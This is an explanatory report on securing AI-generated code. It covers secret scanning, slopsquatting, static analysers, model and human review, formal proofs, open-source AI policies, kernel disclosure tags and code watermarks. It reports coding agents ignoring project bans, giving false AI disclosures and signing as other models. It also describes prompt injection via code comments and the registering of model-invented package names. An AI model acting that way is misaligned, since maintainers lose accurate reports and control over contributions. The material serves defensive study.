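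Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. It doesn't need an expected result for each input, but it can't find a mistake that never causes a crash, such as the missing ownership check. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs, which break an implicit rule about how the software should work and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

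### Secret scanning

A secret scanner can check each commit, a saved set of changes to a project, in the same way that it checks training data. It would probably find the shop's storage key because the key has a known format. Scanning is most useful before the commit leaves the programmer's computer, since the owner has to replace any key that has already become public.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives the largest count of leaked secrets. The company, which sells secret scanning, examined 1.94 billion public GitHub commits from 2025 and found 28.65 million new secrets. About 1.5% of all commits exposed a secret, compared with 3.2% of commits that named Claude Code as a co-author.

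The exact 3.2% is doubtful because GitGuardian also reports that Claude Code's leaks peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits (3.1%), and a yearly average can't exceed the worst month. The two figures must come from different counts. The ratio of about two to one is more believable, because Claude Code accounted for 0.4% of the commits and 0.9% of the leaks.

From April, Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long on average as those of people working without it, so its leaks per line may have been close to normal. By December its leak rate had fallen to 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, the same as for people working without it. GitGuardian's website summary gives the 3.2% but leaves out this fall. The company links the improvement to the release of a better model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September. The users had changed too, since Claude Code went from 22 labelled commits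 in January to 2.16 million in December, and the data can't separate the two causes.

In GitGuardian's data, 35% of critical incidents involved secrets with no fixed format, which are harder for scanners to recognise. Scans of commits also miss the 28% of incidents that happened entirely outside code, in chat messages, support tickets and shared documents. Owners often fail to replace leaked secrets, and more than 64% of those that worked in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

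### Packages that don't exist

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, usually with plausible names. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the invented names and register a malicious package under one of them. The next developer who follows the same suggestion installs the malicious package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated a well-known 2024 measurement on five newer models. In April 2026, each model answered about 40,000 programming questions, half about Python and half about JavaScript. In November, Churilov checked the packages named in the answers against PyPI and npm, the main public collections of Python and JavaScript packages.

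| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the best result in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. In the 2024 study, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, is now level with the commercial models, which have improved little since that study. Stronger models have appeared since April. None of the five tested models could look anything up, and a coding agent that searches the package registry before it answers should invent far fewer names.

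Checking that a package exists does not protect against an attacker who has registered a name invented by a model, because the package then passes the check. The check catches only unregistered names, for which installation would fail anyway. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on users' own computers were already on PyPI, as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes of other packages.

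Few invented package names have been registered so far. Of the 2,282 in Churilov's study, 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later. If those 25 appear in answers as often as the other invented names, roughly 3 answers in 10,000 would recommend an invented package that someone has since registered. Most of the 25 may be harmless, because researchers and defenders also reserve names, but at least one package contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

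The 104 package names that all five models invented would be the most useful to an attacker, since a single package could reach users of all five. Churilov's own list of such names was accidentally public for six months, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. Publication had no visible effect, but the comparison was too small to detect any rise smaller than one from 1% to about 10%.

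A better registry check also looks at the package's age, number of users and any record of malware, and warns if its name is very close to an existing one. Of the 104 shared names, 54 were one character away from a registered package's name. Registries can also refuse risky names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 of the more than 100 Python names on an earlier list open to registration.

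An approved list is stricter, because the build can install only packages that someone on the team has accepted. The build would reject the invented PDF package in the shop's change whether or not an attacker had registered it. The list causes a delay whenever the agent needs a new package, and its protection depends on how well the team inspects each package before accepting it.

A project that pins its packages records the exact version of each one, usually with a fingerprint of its contents, and installs only those versions. This protects it from a malicious update, such as the unauthorised release of Cline's program, but not from a package that was already malicious when the agent first chose it. Pinned projects also miss security fixes until someone updates the recorded versions.

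### Static analysis compared with human reviewers

Static analysis is well suited to finding the shop's unsafe database query, because the flaw follows a familiar pattern. The analyser can trace the customer's text through the program to the query without running anything. It would not flag the missing check on who owns an invoice, because it has no rule about ownership.

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) measured how often analysers are right about generated code. They used 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task could easily lead to one particular flaw. A trained student checked every program for that flaw, a second checked a tenth of them, and a faculty expert settled disagreements. The reviewers found the flaw in 39% of the programs. The last column below is calculated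 from the other figures.

| Analyser | Recall | Share of alarms that were correct | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | about 11% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | about 32% |

Semgrep missed nearly half of the flawed programs and wrongly flagged about as many sound ones, so its pass rate of 60% was close to the reviewers' 61%. A study that compared only these totals would not have revealed the errors. This is another reason to distrust small differences between methods in studies that use these analysers for their scores.

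Analysers did much better in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), where CodeQL agreed with a manual inspection on 37 of 40 generated programs, raising one false alarm and missing two flaws. But the benchmark's creators built it around flaws that CodeQL can detect. They had also already inspected its rules and reported two errors, which CodeQL's developers fixed.

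Whether an analyser catches a flaw depends heavily on whether it has a rule for it. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found that CodeQL covered only some of the weaknesses on a standard list of the 25 most dangerous. In *PurpCode* (2025), CodeQL found 4 of 25 critical weaknesses in a set of generated programs, and Amazon's CodeGuru found 11. Whole applications are no easier to check. Lunghi and colleagues report that on BaxBench, Semgrep raised an alert on 32.4% of the DeepSeek applications that testers successfully attacked.

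### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 30% of flaws. If their misses are independent, the second catches 70% of what the first let through, and the share that gets past both is

0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, or 9%.

If two checks each miss 30% of flaws and their misses are independent, 9% of flaws get past both, or 90 out of 1,000. If both miss exactly the same flaws, 30% get past, or 300 out of 1,000. If each check catches every flaw the other misses, none get past. A team therefore can't determine how good the combination is from the individual miss rates alone.

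Firouzi and Ghafari's data make it possible to work this out for a real pair. CodeQL caught 34% of the flawed programs, Semgrep 54%, and 30% were caught by both. Together they caught

34% + 54% − 30% = 58%,

and missed 42%. With independent misses they would have missed only 0.66 × 0.46, or about 30%. Nearly everything CodeQL found, Semgrep had found already, so adding CodeQL to Semgrep lowered the misses from 46% to 42%. It also raised the false positive rate by about 5 percentage points.

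A team usually gains more from adding a different kind of check than from adding another analyser. Two analysers overlap because they look for similar patterns, whereas a secret scanner and an ownership test barely overlap. Adding checks also adds false alarms, and someone has to deal with each one.

### Review by a model

A language model can review a change alongside its description and look for what the programmer forgot. It is the first check so far with a reasonable chance of detecting that the invoice code never compares the customer with the owner. Anthropic's December 2026 study tested four ways of using models to find logic bugs, and the simplest ones worked best.

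Current models catch most bugs in small pieces of code, but some also reject a lot of correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes RTLReview-Bench, a test in which 12 current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy Verilog modules. Simulation had confirmed which module in each pair was correct. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. They rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones, so a team should measure how often a model rejects its own correct code before letting it block releases. The test covered functional bugs in chip designs, and the miss rate for security flaws in a large web application could be much higher.

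*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) calls this excessive strictness "overcorrection". Researchers have found that one cause is reviewers demanding error handling that the task doesn't need. Code reviewers also respond to surface features unrelated to correctness, according to research cited in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*. An attacker could exploit this, or hide an instruction to the reviewer in a code comment, so a reviewing model needs the same protection from prompt injection as a coding agent.

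#### Whether models go easy on their own code

Many teams use the same model to write and review. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measures leniency by comparing a model's verdicts with test results. For n programs, the bias is

(programs the model calls correct − programs that pass the tests) ÷ n.

If a model approves 8 of its own 10 programs and 5 pass, its bias is +0.3. If it also approves 8 of 10 programs by others when 5 pass, it is equally lenient with both. Only a difference between the two biases would suggest favouritism. A model with zero bias could still get every verdict wrong by approving five bad programs and rejecting five good ones.

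The evidence that models favour their own code when reviewing it is still weak. Research has found that language models can prefer answers resembling their own in general. In code, model judges underestimated the correctness of human-written programs, but a judge could do that without preferring its own work to another model's. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment, which keeps the code the same and changes only what the judge is told about its source.

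Self-review can fail even when a model doesn't favour its own code, because a model that doesn't know about a flaw will miss it both when writing the code and when reviewing it. GPT-4o criticised and revised its own code in all 1,080 of Firouzi and Ghafari's samples, and 39% were still vulnerable. The revised programs were secure more often when its criticism named a particular line or weakness (64%) than when it gave general advice such as "sanitize inputs" (56%).

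In one case, GPT-4o repeatedly presented a faulty check on web addresses as secure, and neither analyser flagged it. When the researchers mentioned the type of attack, the model found the problem and fixed it. A different model may provide that hint, though two models trained on similar data will also miss some of the same flaws.

### Review by a person

Someone who works for the shop knows that invoices are private, even if nobody wrote it down. That knowledge is the main advantage of human review, but it helps only if the reviewer thinks to apply it.

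Reviewers' results depend heavily on what they are asked to look for. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues had 150 developers review code containing a vulnerability. Developers asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to find it, and a security checklist brought no significant further improvement. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, two reviewers looked for one named flaw in each program and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Lunghi and colleagues' two experts had to judge security in general and agreed far less often.

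Other experiments have studied people writing code with an assistant, and the early ones conflict. Perry and colleagues, in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), gave 47 people, mostly students, programming tasks such as encrypting text and querying a database. The 33 who had an assistant generally wrote less secure code than the 14 who didn't, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. On the database task, 12 of the 33 with an assistant (36%) left their program open to SQL injection, compared with one of the 14 without (7%), though both groups were small.

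*Lost at C* (Sandoval and colleagues, 2023) found much less harm. In the study, 58 students programmed a shopping list in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. In a 2024 study of GitHub Copilot by Asare and colleagues, with 25 participants, solutions to the harder problems were more secure when participants had access to Copilot, but access made no difference on the easier one.

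The results probably differ partly because the tasks did. An assistant trained on outdated encryption examples can mislead a student who would otherwise have read the documentation. In C, an assistant may prevent as many memory errors as it causes. All three experiments used assistants that are now obsolete, so their rates are no longer good estimates for current ones. The false confidence that Perry and colleagues observed depends less on the model, so it may well have lasted.

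Oh and colleagues studied deliberate attacks in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2024). Thirty professional developers completed three programming tasks with a poisoned chat assistant, a poisoned completion tool or no tool. Those with the chat assistant were the most likely to put insecure code in their programs. A chat assistant can supply a whole solution at once, which may have given them less reason to examine each line. The groups were too small for a precise estimate, but experience didn't protect these developers.

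None of these experiments tests how well a person reviews a long change that an agent wrote alone, which is now a common situation. The closest large study is Anthropic's 2026 experiment on approval prompts, where most testers approved a dangerous command. Reviewing code is a different task, and reviewers usually have more time for it. Still, a team that relies on reviewers to catch what every other check missed should occasionally plant a harmless flaw to see whether anyone finds it.

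### Machine-checked proof

Tests try only some of a program's possible inputs. An input of just ten bytes has 256^10, or about 1.2 × 10^24, possible values, and trying them all at a million tests per second would take about 38 billion years. In formal verification, someone writes a specification that states precisely what the program must do, then constructs a mathematical proof that the program meets it. The proof covers all inputs within its limits. A small, trusted program checks every step of the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote it.

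The difficulty with formal verification has always been the labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass an arbitrary input to part of the library. The project turned each test into a specification by replacing "this input doesn't crash the program" with "no input crashes the program". Claude then had to prove that the compiled program, the instructions the processor runs, met this specification. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs came to about 180 million lines,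 and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library. They show that, for inputs under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They do not cover the other processors that most computers use, for which the compiler produces different instructions, or programs that call a library in ways that no fuzz test does.

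A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Proving its answers correct takes a fuller specification. The project did this for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, by proving that it follows the published standard. Few features have such a standard. The shop's invoices don't, so the team would have to write its own specification, and if it left out the rule about ownership, the insecure program could pass with a valid proof.

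Even specialists often make mistakes in specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited a benchmark for verified code and found that 80 of its 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as models make proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. Their company sells verification services, but the audit supports their argument.

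Proof currently makes most sense for code that many programs share, that reads files from strangers and whose correct behaviour is easy to state, such as file readers, compression and encryption. For the invoice feature, the shop could use a PDF library proven not to crash and write an ordinary test for the ownership rule. If it wanted to prove some of its own code, the best candidate would be the short function that decides who may open an invoice, with a specification brief enough for the people who run the shop to read and correct.

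## Policies for generated code and the evidence behind them

A check protects a project only if someone runs it and acts on the result. Many projects and companies have therefore adopted policies for AI-generated code that set out who may contribute it, what contributors must disclose and who is responsible for mistakes.

A policy can fail because people ignore it or because the check it requires is weak. Suppose a team has to scan every generated change with Semgrep, which caught 54% of the flawed programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's test. If the team scans only half of its changes, it catches about 0.5 × 0.54 = 27% of the flawed ones, assuming the unscanned changes are no worse than the rest. Full compliance would raise that to 54%, which is the most that stricter enforcement could achieve. Research on policies mostly measures whether people or agents comply, and rarely whether the code became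 safer.

### What open-source projects require

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and found AI policies in 245, or about 12%. They added the policies of 36 other well-known projects and organisations and classified all 281 by hand.

| Rule | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI-written code | 83.3% |
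| Requires close human involvement, such as reviewing and testing | 67.3% |
| Requires disclosure of AI use | 48.8% |
| Holds the human contributor responsible | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI in comments and discussions | 27.8% |
| Forbids AI-written code | 14.9% |

Of 92 separate policy files that the team tracked, 84 were created in 2026, and about half of the 92 had already been revised. Many policies threaten sanctions, most commonly closing poor contributions with little or no review and banning the people who send them.

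*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, found that 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions. The rise to 83.3% in the later study isn't good evidence that projects are becoming more permissive, because that study covered more projects and searched more kinds of file.

### Opposing rules at Gentoo, NetBSD and Linux

Gentoo, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, has one of the strictest rules. Its *AI policy* (2024) bans contributions created with the help of AI language tools. The project's council gave three reasons. Generated code might infringe someone's copyright or weaken Gentoo's own, plausible but wrong contributions take reviewers too much effort to check, and the AI industry raises ethical concerns such as its energy use. Gentoo can still distribute AI software, and the council can revisit the ban for a tool that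 avoids these problems.

NetBSD, another operating system, doesn't allow generated code without prior written approval from its core team. *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024) places generated code under an older rule against "tainted" code, meaning code that the project may have no right to distribute. NetBSD presumes that all generated code is tainted.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accepts AI-assisted code. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, opposes bans on particular tools. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), he argues that developers need to understand their code, whichever tools they used to write it.

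NetBSD and the Linux kernel project are both concerned about copyright but assign the risk differently. NetBSD refuses code whose origin it can't verify, while the Linux project makes the person who submits the code vouch for it. That person is then responsible for the code, but may not be able to tell whether a model has copied someone's work.

Gentoo's argument about quality is the most dated of its three, since models have improved a lot since April 2024. The argument about reviewers' time may be stronger now, because people can produce plausible changes much faster than volunteers can check them. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer stepped down because of the time wasted on poor AI-generated patches. One resignation doesn't show how common the problem is, and nobody has published a measurement of whether bans reduce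 reviewers' workload or the number of flaws.

### Whether coding agents obey project rules

There is better evidence on whether agents comply with projects' AI rules. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four coding agents on 106 real bug reports from 49 projects with such rules. Each agent had a copy of the project, including its rules, and prepared a contribution in a sandbox. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the range of compliance across the four.

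| Rule | Without help | Rule quoted in a file the agent loads | After one message naming the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't contribute AI-written code | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose AI use truthfully | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | Not measured | 0–33% |

The rates were low partly because the agents rarely looked for the rules. They opened the relevant file in only 12 of the 347 unaided runs where it wasn't loaded automatically. Quoting the rule helped three of the four agents disclose their involvement, but barely affected whether they ran the required checks. A message after the violation worked much better for both disclosure and checks.

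With bans, by contrast, even an agent that knew the rule usually broke it. When the researchers named the ban and asked the agents to withdraw their work, the agents did so in only 13 of 117 runs. GPT-5.5 never withdrew its work, although it refused in 3 of 30 runs when the ban was quoted from the start. The paper's results contradict its summary, which says that agents never refused under any condition.

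The 0% comes from agents working alone, so it doesn't measure how often people obey bans. A person who knows about a ban can obey it by not using an agent. The samples are also small, particularly for leaving a step to a person, where each agent had only 9 or 10 valid runs.

Yang and colleagues recommend enforcing bans outside the agent, for example with a program that closes AI-written contributions. The program could identify these from honest disclosures, but some agents gave false ones. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI was involved. The software that runs the agent could prevent false names by adding the model's real name itself.

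### Disclosure and the kernel's abandoned tag

The Linux kernel tried a formal disclosure rule and then dropped it. The original version of *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and model version. In *coding-assistants*, a discussion on the kernel's mailing list, Corbet (2026) recalled that the project wanted these details so it could find the code a model had helped to write if a court ruled against that model on copyright, or if the model turned out to be prone to a certain type of security flaw.

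In July 2026, the maintainer Christian Brauner proposed removing the names because they gave AI companies free advertising. The documentation then asked only for the words "Assisted-by: LLM". That change defeated both purposes Corbet had described, since both depend on knowing which model was involved. The tag could still alert reviewers to AI-written code. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, defended it for that reason in the thread *Documentation*, saying it already helped with many patches.

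The number of tagged commits rose quickly. LWN counted 31 in Linux 7.0. Corbet found 706 in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and Linuxiac reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits for Linux 7.3 were tagged. Nobody knows how much of the rise came from better compliance rather than greater use of AI. If contributors used AI for 20% of those 18,533 commits, about half of the commits that needed a tag had one, but if they used it for 50%, the share falls to a fifth.

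Maintainers can't easily close that gap. Stoakes (2026), in *coding-assistants*, quotes Vlastimil Babka's point that contributors can deny using AI and there is no definite proof. At least one maintainer also removed the tags before accepting patches, according to the patch discussion in Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*. In October, the kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed dropping the requirement, and Kroah-Hartman now agreed. By November, the Linux kernel documentation no longer included it.

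Except for small edits such as spelling corrections, Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still asks contributors to disclose which tools they used, what they asked the tools for and which parts of the change were affected. A maintainer may then treat the contribution normally, ask for more tests or reject it.

Disclosure is also rare elsewhere. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) compared 11 quantum computing projects with eight other scientific projects written in Python. In the median quantum project, 0.43% of pull requests in 2026 disclosed AI use, compared with 4.56% in the median project of the other group. All eight of the other projects asked for disclosure, but only three of the quantum projects did. These requests may explain part of the difference, although contributors to the two groups may also use AI at different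 rates. One person can distort such figures. In one project, half of the commits in 2026 disclosed AI use, but a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

Some projects require coding agents to disclose AI use and others forbid it, so an agent that handles disclosure the same way everywhere would break some projects' rules. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the instruction files that projects write for agents. Among those with rules for commit messages, 7.4% prohibited crediting an AI and 3.5% required it. For pull requests, nearly 6% required disclosure and 1.9% prohibited it.

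Projects also disagree about how much AI help needs disclosing. The Godot project, which develops a program for making games, presumes changes under 15 lines are trivial. A length threshold suits copyright better than security, because a short change can still remove a password check.

*To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) explains that disclosing AI use is meant to help reviewers decide how closely to examine a change. However, contributors who expect harsher treatment if they disclose have a reason to stay silent. No published experiment has tested whether reviewers find more flaws in code when it is labelled as AI-generated.

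### Responsibility and mandatory review

The Linux kernel's policy relies mainly on a named person to take responsibility for each patch. That person adds a "Signed-off-by" line, certifying that they have the right to submit the code. AI agents may not add this line. Whoever adds it must review all generated code, check its licence and accept full responsibility for the change.

The certificate concerns the right to contribute code, and signing it doesn't make the code secure. The signature's value depends on how carefully the signer works and on whether there is somebody to ask when a flaw appears. A stranger with a new account has less reason to be careful than a regular contributor with a reputation to protect. None of the policies that Hora and colleagues examined states that contributors are not accountable. No study has compared flaws in projects with and without an explicit rule on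 responsibility.

Mandatory review has stronger support, because developers in an experiment were far more likely to find a vulnerability when asked to focus on security. A rule that only requires approval loses most of that benefit, so a team would do better to require reviewers to look for security flaws.

Observations of real projects suggest that reviews can be superficial. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of AI-assisted pull requests came from contributors without ownership of the project's code, which would normally be a reason for extra care. But AI-assisted requests were merged significantly faster, with minimal feedback. They may have been simpler or better written, so the speed alone doesn't prove that reviewers were careless.

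Automated review could reduce the burden on maintainers. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the kernel now has a review bot, and that developers run several leading models on each patch to catch false findings. No one has yet published figures on how much of maintainers' time this saves.

### Approved tools and sensitive code

Many companies let staff use only approved coding tools. An approval can cover the model, its sandbox settings and the contract governing the vendor's use of the company's code. This makes sense because models and their safeguards differ so much between products.

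An approved list can also become outdated within months. SusVibes scores rose so quickly during 2026 that a company reviewing its list once a year may be forcing staff to use a weaker model. There appears to be no published study of whether approved lists reduce flaws or leaks, or of how many employees ignore them.

Other policies keep AI out of sensitive code, such as code that handles passwords, encryption or payments. The kernel's rules allow this by letting each maintainer reject generated code for their own area. Such limits concentrate human effort where a mistake would do the most harm, but a team has to recognise which code is sensitive and might overlook something like the shop's invoice download. The benefit of these limits is also untested.

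### Watermarks and other records of origin

Disclosure depends on honesty, so researchers have tried to put a record of origin into the code itself. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before each step, and the model slightly favours the green ones. A detector with the same key counts the green tokens and computes

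z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones and γ is the share that would be green by chance.

If γ is 0.5 and a program has 100 tokens, 70 of them green, then z is (70 − 50) ÷ 5 = 4. Unmarked code would reach that score by chance about once in 30,000 programs. If a programmer replaces half of the tokens at random, about 60 will be green and z falls to 2. Unmarked code would reach that score about once in 44 programs, which is far too often to justify an accusation.

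Code is hard to watermark because the rules of the language often leave only one correct next token. Comments can be worded more freely, so they can hold much of the watermark. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) found that deleting the comments, which doesn't affect how a program works, significantly weakened two leading watermarks. *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (2024) had already found that realistic changes to Python programs could easily make watermarks undetectable.

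Newer watermark designs survive some edits better. *MCGMark* (2024) reports relatively good results for 50 watermarked programs under eight kinds of edit. A fixed test of 50 programs is not enough to establish its claim that the watermark can't be removed.

*SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) hides a message of several bits in generated code, which could identify the model or the user. After every variable and function name was changed, the detector still recovered 82.27% of the bits from CodeLlama's programs and 83.77% from DeepSeek-Coder's, compared with 50% for guessing. If errors were independent, it would recover an entire eight-bit message only 21% to 24% of the time without error correction.

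A complete rewrite by another language model is a harder test, and a realistic one, since programmers routinely ask models to tidy up code. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *RoCoMark* that existing watermarks often degrade severely under such rewriting. They train their own watermark against a rewriting model over several rounds and report that it holds up against five language models. An attacker who adapts to this watermark might still defeat it.

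Even a perfect watermark identifies only code from models whose developers use it, and someone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. It also doesn't show whether the code is secure. Other records, such as commit histories and lists of a program's components, are easier to read but depend on people filling them in correctly. These records help most after a problem appears, because a team can use them to look for other code from the same source.

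### What official texts require in late 2026

Official texts rarely address generated code separately. The most cited US document, NIST's SP 800-218A from July 2024, is voluntary guidance, although a customer can require it in a contract. It mainly covers how to develop AI models, including protecting training data and testing models obtained from others. Generated code falls under SP 800-218, the general framework that SP 800-218A extends, which recommends reviewing source code, testing the finished program and recording where its components came from. These recommendations apply whether a person or a model wrote the code.

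The EU Cyber Resilience Act is binding law. It covers software and connected devices sold or otherwise supplied commercially in the EU, with lighter duties for organisations that support open-source projects. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has to send the authorities

- an early warning within 24 hours,
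- a fuller notification within 72 hours, and
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and a final report is due one month after the fuller notification. The first two deadlines are counted from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, whether or not a model wrote the vulnerable code.

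Most of the act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, take care when they include other people's components, keep a list of those components, and fix flaws during a support period. These duties cover generated code that is part of a product. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act generally wouldn't cover the shop's website, because the shop doesn't supply it as a product, but it would probably cover a phone app for the shop's customers.

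The UK relies on voluntary codes. Its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, has 13 principles, including human responsibility, secure supply chains and testing. They concern the security of AI systems, so they apply more directly to a coding agent than to the programs it writes. The Software Security Code of Practice, published in May 2025, sets out how companies that sell software should develop, test and maintain it securely, whether people or AI models wrote the code.

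The European reporting duties are less than three months old, so it is too early to measure their effect. No published study has tested whether organisations that follow the voluntary texts release generated code with fewer flaws.

### The policies by grade of evidence

The grades in this table describe how well researchers have tested a policy, which is a separate matter from how well it works.

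| Policy | Controlled experiment | Benchmark | Observation | Advice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI-written code | Quoting the ban to agents: 0–10% refused | Agents without help: 0% refused | 14.9% of policies have one | |
| Disclosure | Quoting the rule to agents: 20–77% complied | Agents without help: 17–40% complied | About 10% of recent kernel commits tagged | |
| Named responsible person | | Agents without help: 0% left a reserved step to a person | 43.4% of policies have such a rule | |
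| Mandatory review | Focus on security: eight times as likely to find a flaw | Model reviewers caught most bugs but also rejected correct code | AI-assisted requests merged quickly with little feedback | |
| Approved tools | | | | Yes |
| Limits in sensitive code | | | | Yes |
| Watermarks | | Ordinary edits often weaken detection | | |

The evidence on bans ranks high because Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of quoting the rule by giving agents the same tasks with and without it. Bans clearly did poorly as a way to control agents, but the result doesn't show how people behave under a ban or whether a ban reduces flaws. The evidence on approved tools ranks low, even though the policy is sensible. A company could test the policy by introducing the list in randomly chosen teams first and comparing their flaws and leaks with those of the other teams.
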